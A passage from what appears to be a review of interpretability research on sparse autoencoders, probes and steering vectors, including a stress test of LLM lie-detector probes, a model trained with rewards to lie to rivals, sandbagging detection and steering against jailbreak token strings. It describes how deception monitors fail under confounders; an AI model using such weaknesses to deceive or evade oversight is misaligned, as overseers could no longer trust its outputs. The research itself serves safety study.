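|---|---|---|---|---|
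| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the general "a" direction. At the largest size, the general latent reappeared and the specific ones no longer contained that direction. The largest SAEs also had more active latents per input, and when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs just as many, the dip disappeared. The dip may therefore have been caused more by overly tight sparsity than by dictionary size.

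A latent that looks mixed on its own can still help identify a concept when researchers read it together with other latents. In a ReLU SAE, each latent has a single flat boundary between the activations that turn it on and those that don't. One such boundary can't isolate a concept whose examples lie in the middle of other concepts' examples, but several can enclose them. In an artificial example of this kind, Zhang and colleagues raised the F1 score (at most 1, and lowered by both misses and false alarms) from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 by requiring seven to be active together. For photographs of tench, a fish, using five latents raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768.

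### Words with several meanings

Ambiguous words are a good test of separation because people have already labelled their senses. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus in which annotators had marked the sense of every use. They first looked at neurons in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Sentences that shared a word but not its meaning activated more similar sets of neurons than sentences that shared a meaning but not the word.

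They then examined published SAEs for GPT-2. For each latent active on an ambiguous word, they compared its average activation on two of the word's senses, such as the financial and the river "bank". If the averages differed by less than half a standard deviation, they called the latent sense-blind. Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of these latents were sense-blind. The figures were nearly the same for dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. For another model, Pythia-410M, the range was 19% to 36%.

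Ait Hou and Hwa measured GPT-2's activations at the ambiguous word itself, before any later clue in the sentence, so the activations might not yet encode the word's sense. This probably explains only part of the failure to distinguish senses. On 20 test words, a linear classifier that used all the neurons at a layer identified the sense 88% of the time, so the information is usually there.

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that sense-blind latents represent word forms and shouldn't count as evidence of superposition. That is plausible for a latent that responds to "bank" in every sense, but much less so for their most striking example, a latent that responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". It was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify a particular word. Its published label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing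 sound or scale", doesn't fit these words either.

A sense-blind latent can still represent a single concept. A latent for "noun", for example, would respond equally to both kinds of bank. The dictionary as a whole might still distinguish the senses by using one latent for the word "bank" and another for finance. The 18% to 32% is therefore the share of latents whose activation doesn't distinguish the senses, and the share that wrongly merge two concepts is probably smaller.

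### The latents that contribute most

Averages over a whole dictionary can be misleading if a few latents account for much of the activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each latent's dominance, meaning its average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active of the thousands of latents made up 7.8% of the total.

More than 600 SAEs were tested to see whether the dominant latents were also the clearest. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent from its 20 strongest examples, then used only that explanation to rank three new examples by how strongly they would activate the latent. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The dominant latents did worse in 65% of the SAEs.

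The gap is small, and it didn't appear consistently in larger models. It appeared in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models, which is no better than chance. The score also doesn't measure how many concepts a latent represents, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge. A latent can score badly because it mixes concepts or because the explanation was poor.

Zhang and Wang's artificial data gives more direct evidence, since they knew all 128 concepts in advance. In 71 of 105 SAEs, the dominant latents were significantly worse at favouring their best-matching concept over the runner-up. Zhang and Wang also searched for each latent's best match among single concepts, pairs with both concepts present, and pairs with either one present. On held-out data, the dominant latents had an average correlation of 0.62 with "either of two concepts", 0.45 with a single concept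 and 0.14 with "both", which is a clear case of readout aliasing. The other latents showed the same order at lower values.

The same study describes the reverse problem, which Zhang and Wang call sharding, where several latents write almost the same direction in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had an overlap of 0.74, but the latents were active 316 and 57 times and only 7 times together. Someone who examined only one would miss much of what the model does with that direction.

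### Penalising latents that are easy to decompose

If ordinary training rewards mixing, researchers can add a term that punishes it. In 2024 Bussmann and colleagues had trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a first one. It showed that a latent for Einstein was roughly a sum of "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two together. The small SAE tries to rebuild each direction $d_i$ of the main dictionary from a few shared components, giving $\hat{d}_i$, and the main SAE pays a penalty proportional to the average of

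$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The penalty is close to 0 when the small SAE's reconstruction is poor and rises towards 1 as it improves. The constant $\sigma$ sets how good the reconstruction has to be to incur a large penalty. Training therefore pushes the main dictionary towards directions that aren't simple combinations of components it uses elsewhere.

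The penalty had the intended effect on the word "cookies". In an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 9B, one latent responded both to baking and to the files that websites use to track visitors. With the penalty, one latent responded to the food and two others to the browser data. Levinson treats the Gemma results as tentative because these SAEs had not finished training.

The main experiment used GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and an average of 64 active in both versions of the SAE. The penalty reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. When Levinson substituted the penalized SAE's reconstruction for the real activation, the language model's prediction loss was 3.1% above normal, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. Mencattini and colleagues predict that less mixing means more error when the number of active latents is fixed, which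 is consistent with these results.

The gain in clarity was modest. A language model scored how well each description fit its latent, and the average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, though this kind of score can also be high for mixed latents. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. Some apparently clean splits lowered the score. One latent for "too" scored 0.727, while its two replacements, for "too hot" and "me too", scored 0.681 and 0.174. Raising the penalty to its highest setting made the latents more correlated and increased the error by 13% to 20%.

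The small SAE has room only for components that many latents share, so it would struggle to decompose a mixture of two concepts that appear nowhere else in the dictionary, and that mixture would escape the penalty. The method also penalizes any direction that is easy to rebuild, including a latent for Einstein that a researcher might reasonably want to keep.

### Broad concepts and real mixtures

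Some latents that look mixed may just be broad. A latent that responds to potatoes, soup and cake has a single meaning if it stands for food. Zhang and colleagues found that only 5% of their letter latents closely matched the letter. The latent for "b", for instance, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". But many of these latents had a recognisable pattern, roughly "this letter near the start". Zhang and colleagues infer that whether a latent counts as polysemantic depends on the vocabulary people use to describe it.

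Peng and colleagues offer a less subjective way to decide whether a broad latent is a real concept or a mixture. Their theory assumes that there is a fixed dictionary of atomic concepts, that each activation is a sum of a few of them, and that the activation is enough to recover which ones. They prove that this dictionary is essentially unique if the data contains a rich enough variety of combinations. Any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many entries for at least one activation. They also prove that a small SAE with the right sparsity will recover the most common concepts, and that larger ones recover more. On this view, a broad latent is a mixture if it splits up in much larger dictionaries, and otherwise a real concept.

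By this test, both coherent broad latents and mixtures exist. The largest dictionary for one embedding model contained chains such as "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns", with a latent at every level. Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, but more narrow ones, which supports the idea that many broad latents are coherent. But one latent in a dictionary of about 4,000 latents responded to the word "transform", mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. These had separate latents in the dictionary of 131,072, so the original latent is better described as a mixture than as a broad concept of things connected with the string *transform*.

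SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared 26% to 59% of their directions, depending on the pair. For principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't require sparsity, the typical figure was 1%. We would expect less agreement between SAEs if their directions only summarized the training data.

The theory's guarantee is weak, however. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms covered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For 131,072 latents, that is about 360 atoms times an unknown constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theory guarantees. The basic theorem also assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. A second theorem allows a specific concept to imply a general one, but it guarantees only that some latent is active in the right cases, not that its direction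 is pure.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, not on the activations inside a model as it generates text. Ait Hou and Hwa's results on GPT-2 dictionaries are a reason for caution about applying it to those activations, because a fourfold increase in dictionary size barely changed the share of sense-blind latents. Those latents may be broad concepts that no dictionary should split, or mixtures that need a different sparsity setting as well as a larger dictionary. Tracking individual latents from the smaller dictionary to the larger one would help distinguish these two cases.

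## Probes and steering vectors that track a different concept

A researcher builds a probe or steering vector by contrasting examples that show a chosen concept, such as honesty, with examples that don't. The probe or vector therefore has a label from the start, unlike a sparse autoencoder latent, but that label can still be wrong.

### What a contrast picks up

The simplest method subtracts the average activation of one set from the average activation of the other. Suppose that each activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, and write $\bar{\alpha}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{\alpha}_i^{-}$ for the average strength of concept $i$ in the two sets. Then

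$$\begin{aligned} v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} &= \sum_i \bar{\alpha}_i^{+}\phi_i - \sum_i \bar{\alpha}_i^{-}\phi_i \\ &= \sum_i \left(\bar{\alpha}_i^{+} - \bar{\alpha}_i^{-}\right)\phi_i. \end{aligned}$$

$v$ includes every concept whose average strength differs between the sets, in proportion to the difference. If the honest examples are also longer and more obedient than the dishonest ones, $v$ includes length and obedience as well as honesty.

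The probe can even rank false answers above true ones. Suppose that every honest training example has truth at strength 1 and obedience at strength 2, and every dishonest one has neither. The vector is $\phi_{\text{truth}} + 2\phi_{\text{obedience}}$, which separates the training examples perfectly. But if the two directions are at right angles, then at the same strengths any true answer that disobeys an instruction gets a reading of 1, and any false answer that obeys gets a reading of 4.

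This example is readout aliasing, since the activations differ and a better direction would separate them. It doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, weights the differences in another way, but the training labels still don't distinguish truth from obedience.

The choice of opposite also affects what a vector tracks. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vector for "calm", made by subtracting the average of many other emotions. Most of those emotions are unpleasant, so the vector mainly separates pleasant from unpleasant, and its meaning shifts whenever the list changes.

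A vector made by averaging activations, without subtracting anything, also keeps whatever all the prompts have in common. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made vectors for "antonym" by averaging the outputs of the attention heads that most affected the answer. They added each vector to Llama 3.1 70B as it completed a prompt ending in "salty". A vector from ordinary English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because the answer options began with brackets. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal across the two formats.

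### A stress test of lie detectors

These mistakes matter most when people rely on a probe for safety. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes for truth, lying and deception still work when a model plays a character who denies plain facts.

They wrote prompts for 15 such personas. Five exist in the real world (a flat-earther, for example), five come from fiction and five from the history of science. Each persona got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question in one short sentence, once as the persona and once as the ordinary assistant. A language model then filtered the answers and one of the researchers reviewed them by hand, leaving 8,916.

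Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the ordinary assistant. They defend this choice on safety grounds, because a user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it. Someone who regards role-play as honest acting could reasonably want a probe that treats role-played falsehoods differently.

In the original data, the prompt is a confounder because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. A probe that detected only the persona prompt would get a perfect score. The researchers made a second version in which the true and false answers follow the same persona prompt, as if the model had given both in character, so a probe has to use the answer itself to tell them apart.

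In this version the true answer is also the less likely one, and it goes against the prompt. To find out which differences the probes were using, the researchers built three more datasets, each setting truth against one possible confounder:

- Likelihood: the model sees a long quiz in which false answers earn points, after which it finds the false answer to the next question more likely.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
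- Instruction compliance: the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer comes in round brackets and the false one in square brackets.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training examples. The table gives the results for Llama. Each number is an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true answer a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

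| Training examples | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
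| Characters with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

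Most of the earlier probes do well with separate prompts, but every one fails at least one of the three confounder tests. They do worst on compliance, where all but one score below 0.4, as we would expect if their directions contained a large share of obedience. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, ranks most pairs the wrong way round with separate prompts and every pair the wrong way round on persona belief. Its other two scores are only moderately above chance.

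The "Did you lie?" probe's score falls from 0.90 to 0.33 under the shared persona prompt. The cause seems to be the persona prompt itself, which makes the true answer both unlikely and contrary to instructions. The probe doesn't seem to fail just because the model didn't write the text in that context, since the score rises to 0.99 when both answers follow the ordinary assistant prompt, where half of them are equally out of place.

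Training data doesn't fully determine which confounder a probe picks up. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scores 0.03 for compliance on Llama and 0.99 on Gemma 3. A probe that passes on one model may therefore fail on another, even if a developer retrains it on the same examples.

### The design of the new probe

The new probe is trained on the same simple statements about cities and Spanish words as the probes in the first two rows of the table, plus statements about chemical symbols. A third of its training examples are forced-opposite questions. For example, the prompt might tell the model to always answer "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both replies and labels "Yes" as the honest one, even though it breaks the instruction and the model gives it a probability below 1%. A direction that relied on obedience or likelihood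 would get all of these examples wrong.

On Llama, much of the improvement came from changing which token the probe reads. The plain-text probe reads the last token of a statement, and its score under the shared persona prompt rose from 0.61 to 0.90 when it instead read the marker that ends the model's turn. The forced-opposite questions raised the persona score less, from 0.89 with the chat version to 0.98, but they raised the compliance score from about 0.1 to 1. The chemical symbols made almost no difference.

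As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, the perfect scores on the confounder tests aren't surprising, because they designed the training data around those confounders. The persona results are a fairer test, since the training data contained no personas. There the probe averaged at least 0.90 on all three models, though it was weaker on some fictional characters, with a low of 0.69 for a British wizard on Gemma 3. On that model, a probe trained on replies to the same prompt scored slightly higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.90.

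### Many directions with one effect

One direction can contain several concepts, but several directions can also have the same effect on a model's behaviour. A successful steering experiment then doesn't show which of them the model itself uses. This is a form of non-identifiability, which also affects circuits.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it is unavoidable. A model's final layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. For a small enough steering strength $a$, adding $av$ to the activation changes the logits $o$ approximately linearly:

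$$o(h + av) \approx o(h) + aJv.$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, it lies in the null space of $J$, and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv.$$

So adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ doesn't change its effect on the output, and no test of the outputs can distinguish between these infinitely many vectors.

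A good steering vector can be a bad probe. If $v$ is a steering vector for honesty and $v_0$ is a direction for French that does not affect the output at this layer, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer equally well, but the reading along $v + v_0$ rises whenever the text is French.

To test the argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath made steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They altered each steering vector by adding random vectors at right angles to it, then used classifiers to score the trait in the model's outputs. Scores with the original and altered vectors differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared two sentiment vectors for Llama extracted by different methods. The vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a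 cosine of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

The figures are less decisive than they look. With 100 test prompts per condition and independent scores, sampling noise alone would give an average difference of about 0.11 between two identical vectors. The value for sentiment in Qwen is 0.206 in the main results, although the accompanying text puts every value below 0.2, and it falls to 0.150 with more random vectors. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, three of the ten averages were between 0.24 and 0.29. In another experiment, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness were about 0.7 on ordinary prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these differences to noisy classifiers, but the measure divides by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should normally make a real difference look smaller.

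A more basic problem is that a random direction may have little effect on a trait. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its typical overlap with any particular direction is about 1/64, so adding it leaves the original steering vector intact and contributes almost nothing along the direction that matters. Models also seem to dampen small changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards various directions and measured the effect on a late layer. In their example from Gemma-2-9B, vectors for wealth and gender had more effect than random ones at every angle. Across six models, an even mixture of two such concept vectors also had to be larger than either one alone to produce the same response, which would not happen if models responded only to the size of a change.

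The experiments also don't establish an exact null space. The Jacobian depends on the input, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another, and the argument requires a vector that has no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how activations varied across 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so about 95% of a 4,096-dimensional space would be counted as null space regardless of how the model used it. The output might also be very sensitive to a direction along which activations never vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the space they estimated coincides with the null space.

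Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements of the logits count against an exact null space. For Qwen, adding a random vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits about as much as steering had (118 and 113 for truthfulness). A vector in the null space would not have changed them. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more, and that the ratio of the two changes was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. However, the difference between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either, so a model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of 0.71. The random vectors seem to have changed the output considerably, but not the trait that the classifier scored.

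The two sentiment vectors are more interesting, because neither is just the other plus a random component. Similar effects would still mean little if both effects were weak, and steering can have a weak effect even when a model represents the concept. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a non-linear probe could recover the answers to simple tasks from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, although steering there had no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered at middle layers. Comparing each sentiment vector with no steering would show how much their agreement means.

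Work on refusal, where models decline harmful requests, gives better evidence that several directions can have the same effect. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for further refusal directions after the first. Each new direction had to be independent of the others, meaning that removing either one from the activations barely changed the reading on the other. The search found several that affected refusal more than random vectors did, though the effect shrank as more were added. So one successful refusal vector doesn't show that the model has a single refusal direction. This conclusion doesn't depend on a null space, since each direction has its own effect.

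### How precisely a contrast fixes a direction

If the examples left the direction largely undetermined, two researchers who used different examples of the same contrast should get different vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, such as warmth versus coldness. For each concept, a language model invented a setting and wrote two stories in it, one for each side of the contrast. The team collected 1,000 stories per side in five languages and ten genres, and calculated the difference of means.

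Two vectors for the same concept, made from separate halves of the stories, typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Vectors for similar concepts were close but distinguishable. Warmth and empathy, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.943 in Qwen3-8B, an angle of about 19 degrees. In three models, every concept's vector was separated from its nearest neighbour by more than 2.4 times the estimated error in its direction.

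This is good evidence against the idea that concept vectors are arbitrary, but it doesn't refute Venkatesh and Kurapath. They asked whether outputs alone determine a direction, while Scherbakov and colleagues calculated their vectors directly from activations. A confounder present throughout the stories would appear in both halves and be reproduced just as precisely. For example, the word "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. A classifier that used only words could separate the two sides of a typical concept with an AUROC of 0.986.

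The researchers checked whether the vectors depended on such words by replacing the 60 most distinctive ones for each of ten concepts. Eight of the new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals. The vector for "utilitarian push" changed much more, with a cosine of 0.78. For most of these concepts, the vector doesn't depend heavily on the replaced words, though it may depend on subtler differences in style.

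A precise direction can still give an ambiguous reading. The empathy and warmth directions have a cosine similarity of 0.943, so an activation that contains only empathy gives a reading on the warmth direction 94% as high as on the empathy direction. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat a high reading as evidence for a concept, but warn that a nearby direction may have caused it.

Different directions can also classify almost equally well. The vectors made from eight stories per side separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors made independently for the same concept had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a particular direction.

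The study also includes a better steering control, which replaces the concept vector with a random one instead of adding the two together. The researchers used strings of odd tokens that trick models into answering harmful requests, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The choice of direction clearly mattered in two of the three models. Steering Qwen3-8B along safety-related vectors cut the average score from 0.53 to 0.08, while random vectors of the same length cut it to 0.38. In Llama-3.1-8B, safety-related vectors cut it from 0.34 to 0.20, and random vectors barely changed it. Neither kind had much effect on Gemma, whose score was already 0.10.

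### Training data that separates the concepts

A concept has no weight in the difference-of-means vector if its average strength is the same in both sets, so researchers can remove an unwanted concept by balancing it across the sets. They can match the examples, as Scherbakov and colleagues did by writing both stories around the same setting. They can also cross the concepts, so that the true answers and the false answers each include some that obey and some that disobey. The forced-opposite questions cross truth and obedience only roughly, but they include enough conflicting cases that obedience no longer predicts the label.

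*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much this can change in an unusually simple setting. A prompt tells the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the correct number and a rival the other number. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test.

A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot learn the difference between "the number is 1" and "the right move is to answer 1", because the two labels are identical in those conversations. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals the labels are opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the true number has an AUROC of $1 - a$ for the required answer. The ally-trained probe's AUROC for the true number was 0.006 in these conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

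The truth was still readable, although the 0.006 result alone might have suggested that the model had learned to hide or erase it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the labels, because the better probe also had twice as many examples and had seen labelled lies to rivals. The prompt states the true number, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it.

Confounded training data doesn't always produce a bad probe. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the number was, the ally-only probes scored 0.82 and 0.97. But a researcher can't tell from the training data whether a probe is good or bad. In another experiment, two probes were both perfect with allies under the same prompt, yet one scored 0.08 with rivals and the other 0.99.

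Training probes on more natural examples may help them track the intended concept. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, while probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception. One plausible reason is that an instruction to deceive adds its own difference between honest and deceptive examples, which is absent when models lie spontaneously.

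Balancing removes a confounder from the vector, but it doesn't remove interference, because the direction for truth may still overlap with the direction for obedience. It also works only for confounders someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.17 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounders probably remain.

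It may be possible to weaken confounders without naming each one. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the activations from a role-play dataset into 100 components and asked a language model which ones seemed to reflect deception in general. Limiting a probe to the 19 most promising components raised its score from 0.71 to 0.88 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Using labelled sandbagging examples to select the components raised the sandbagging score to 0.83 with the same role-play training data. The 100 components therefore included those needed for a much better probe, but their descriptions weren't enough to identify them.

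## Why knowing the parts does not explain their combination

A researcher may not know what a network does when several concepts occur together, even if every direction they use has the right label and gives a reliable reading. Two small examples show why.

### Exclusive-or

A network might need to flag texts that are French or legal, but not both. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or.

| French | Legal | Flag |
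|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four kinds of text are equally common, the network flags half of the French texts and half of the others. Knowing only whether a text is French therefore doesn't help predict the flag, and neither does knowing only whether it is legal. The two readings together determine the flag, but predicting it from them requires knowing the rule. A linear probe on the two readings gets at most three of the four kinds right, for example by flagging every text that is French, legal or both.

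Two ReLU neurons are enough to apply the rule. If $a$ and $b$ are the readings for French and legal, the network can compute

$$\text{flag} = \text{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The first neuron counts how many of the two concepts are present, and the second is active only when both are. These labels are exact, but they would stay the same if the output weights changed, even though the network would behave differently. With a weight of −1 instead of −2 on the second neuron, the network flags every text that is French, legal or both. If the output ignores the first neuron and gives the second a weight of 1, the network flags only French legal texts.

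*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) illustrates this with a medical model. One part computes a risk from age and another computes one from blood pressure. The model might add the two, multiply them, or include an extra term for their interaction, and we can't determine which from the explanations of the parts. The paper therefore recommends explaining each combination separately, with its own hypothesis and evidence. This is easy for two parts, but ten concepts that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and we can't infer what the network does with any combination from ten correct labels.

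Language models may even contain directions for exclusive-ors that they don't seem to need. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reported that linear probes could read the exclusive-or of apparently unrelated concepts. A linear probe can't compute this from the two concepts' own directions, so the activation must contain something besides them. The evidence is mixed. One commenter on the post tested a different model on product reviews that began with either "Alice" or "Bob". Probes read the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but read their exclusive-or with at most 75%, which a plain "or" would also achieve. Another commenter suggested that these directions are a by-product of interference. If a network represents "French" slightly differently when "legal" is also present, a probe can pick up the difference even if the network never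 uses it.

Such directions would give probes another way to fail. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements that aren't about geography. In this data, "true" always has the same value as "either true or about geography, but not both", so the probe may rely equally on both directions. On statements about geography, the two values are always opposite, so the directions' contributions cancel and the probe can't separate true from false. Marks notes that probes don't usually fail this badly. The most likely reason is that the exclusive-or directions are much weaker than the directions for the concepts themselves.

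### Binding

In the exclusive-or example, the two readings contain all the information that the answer requires. Sometimes a list of concepts doesn't. Take a scene with a red square and a blue circle. If the network simply adds up the concept directions, its activation is

$$\phi_{\text{red}} + \phi_{\text{square}} + \phi_{\text{blue}} + \phi_{\text{circle}},$$

which is also the activation for a red circle and a blue square. This is exact aliasing, so no method can recover from this sum which colour belongs to which shape. A network that answers questions about the scene correctly must represent something besides the four concepts.

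In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) survey the ways a network could combine concepts and consider how each would affect the search for concept directions. They call their arguments conjectural, and much of the survey concerns idealized cases.

One way is to transform a concept's direction according to its role. Let $A$ and $B$ be two fixed matrices, one for the first object and one for the second. The scene becomes

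$$A(\phi_{\text{red}} + \phi_{\text{square}}) + B(\phi_{\text{blue}} + \phi_{\text{circle}}),$$

and swapping the colours now changes the activation. To find out whether the first object is red, the network takes the reading along $A\phi_{\text{red}}$. For the second object it uses $B\phi_{\text{red}}$. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations in a space with many dimensions, these two directions are nearly at right angles.

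A researcher who expects one direction for "red" could go wrong in several ways. A probe trained only on scenes where the first object is red will miss a red second object. A probe trained on both kinds of scene can learn the sum of the two directions, which reliably detects red objects but doesn't distinguish which object is red. A sparse autoencoder would probably find both directions and list them as separate latents, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. With $m$ concepts and two roles, the dictionary contains $2m$ entries, and nothing in it shows which ones represent the same concept. Role-specific directions could be one reason why Opiełka and colleagues found nearly orthogonal vectors for "antonym" in two prompt formats.

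Echo features could also explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for steering it. Suppose a layer adds a copy of the previous token's activation, transformed by a matrix $A$, to each token's own activation, and the model has a direction $v$ for toxic content. If a researcher trains a probe on harmless words that follow toxic ones, the probe will find $Av$, the trace of the previous word. Subtracting $Av$ leaves $v$ in place, and $v$ may matter more for what the model writes next.

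An older proposal binds two vectors by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. Each pair of concepts then gets its own direction, so $m$ concepts can produce $m^2$ directions. A rare pair such as "inspiring architecture" might never occur often enough for a dictionary to include it. Early sparse autoencoders found separate latents for prepositions in scientific texts and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. There is less reason to expect this kind of binding in real networks. A study of CLIP, a model of images and text, mostly found no sign of it, though an older type of language network showed some.

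### Identifiers that carry no content

There is much better evidence for a third method, which works like the ID numbers in a database. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the model LLaMA 30B short texts that named two people and the country whose capital each lived in (Alice and France, Bob and Thailand), and then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair its own identifier and marks both members with it, by adding one vector to the person and a different, matching vector to the country. For the $k$-th pair, with person $e$ and country $a$, the activations are

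$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad \text{and} \quad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms hold the content, and the $b$ terms hold only the pair's number. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country with Bob's identifier.

The researchers estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the countries' identifiers without changing the countries themselves. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, because the model gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the people's identifiers had the same effect. When they swapped both, accuracy returned to at least 0.97. Random vectors had almost no effect.

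This is strong evidence that the identifiers cause the binding, and it is a problem for labeling directions by the texts that activate them. An identifier appears on whatever the text mentions second, whether or not the text is about France, Alice or capitals, so its top examples would share no topic. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that identifiers could be practically random from one text to the next, as long as different ones stay far apart. A sparse autoencoder might then find no regular direction to learn. Feng and Steinhardt found that identifiers were more orderly than that in their experiments, and that vectors from one task worked in others. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

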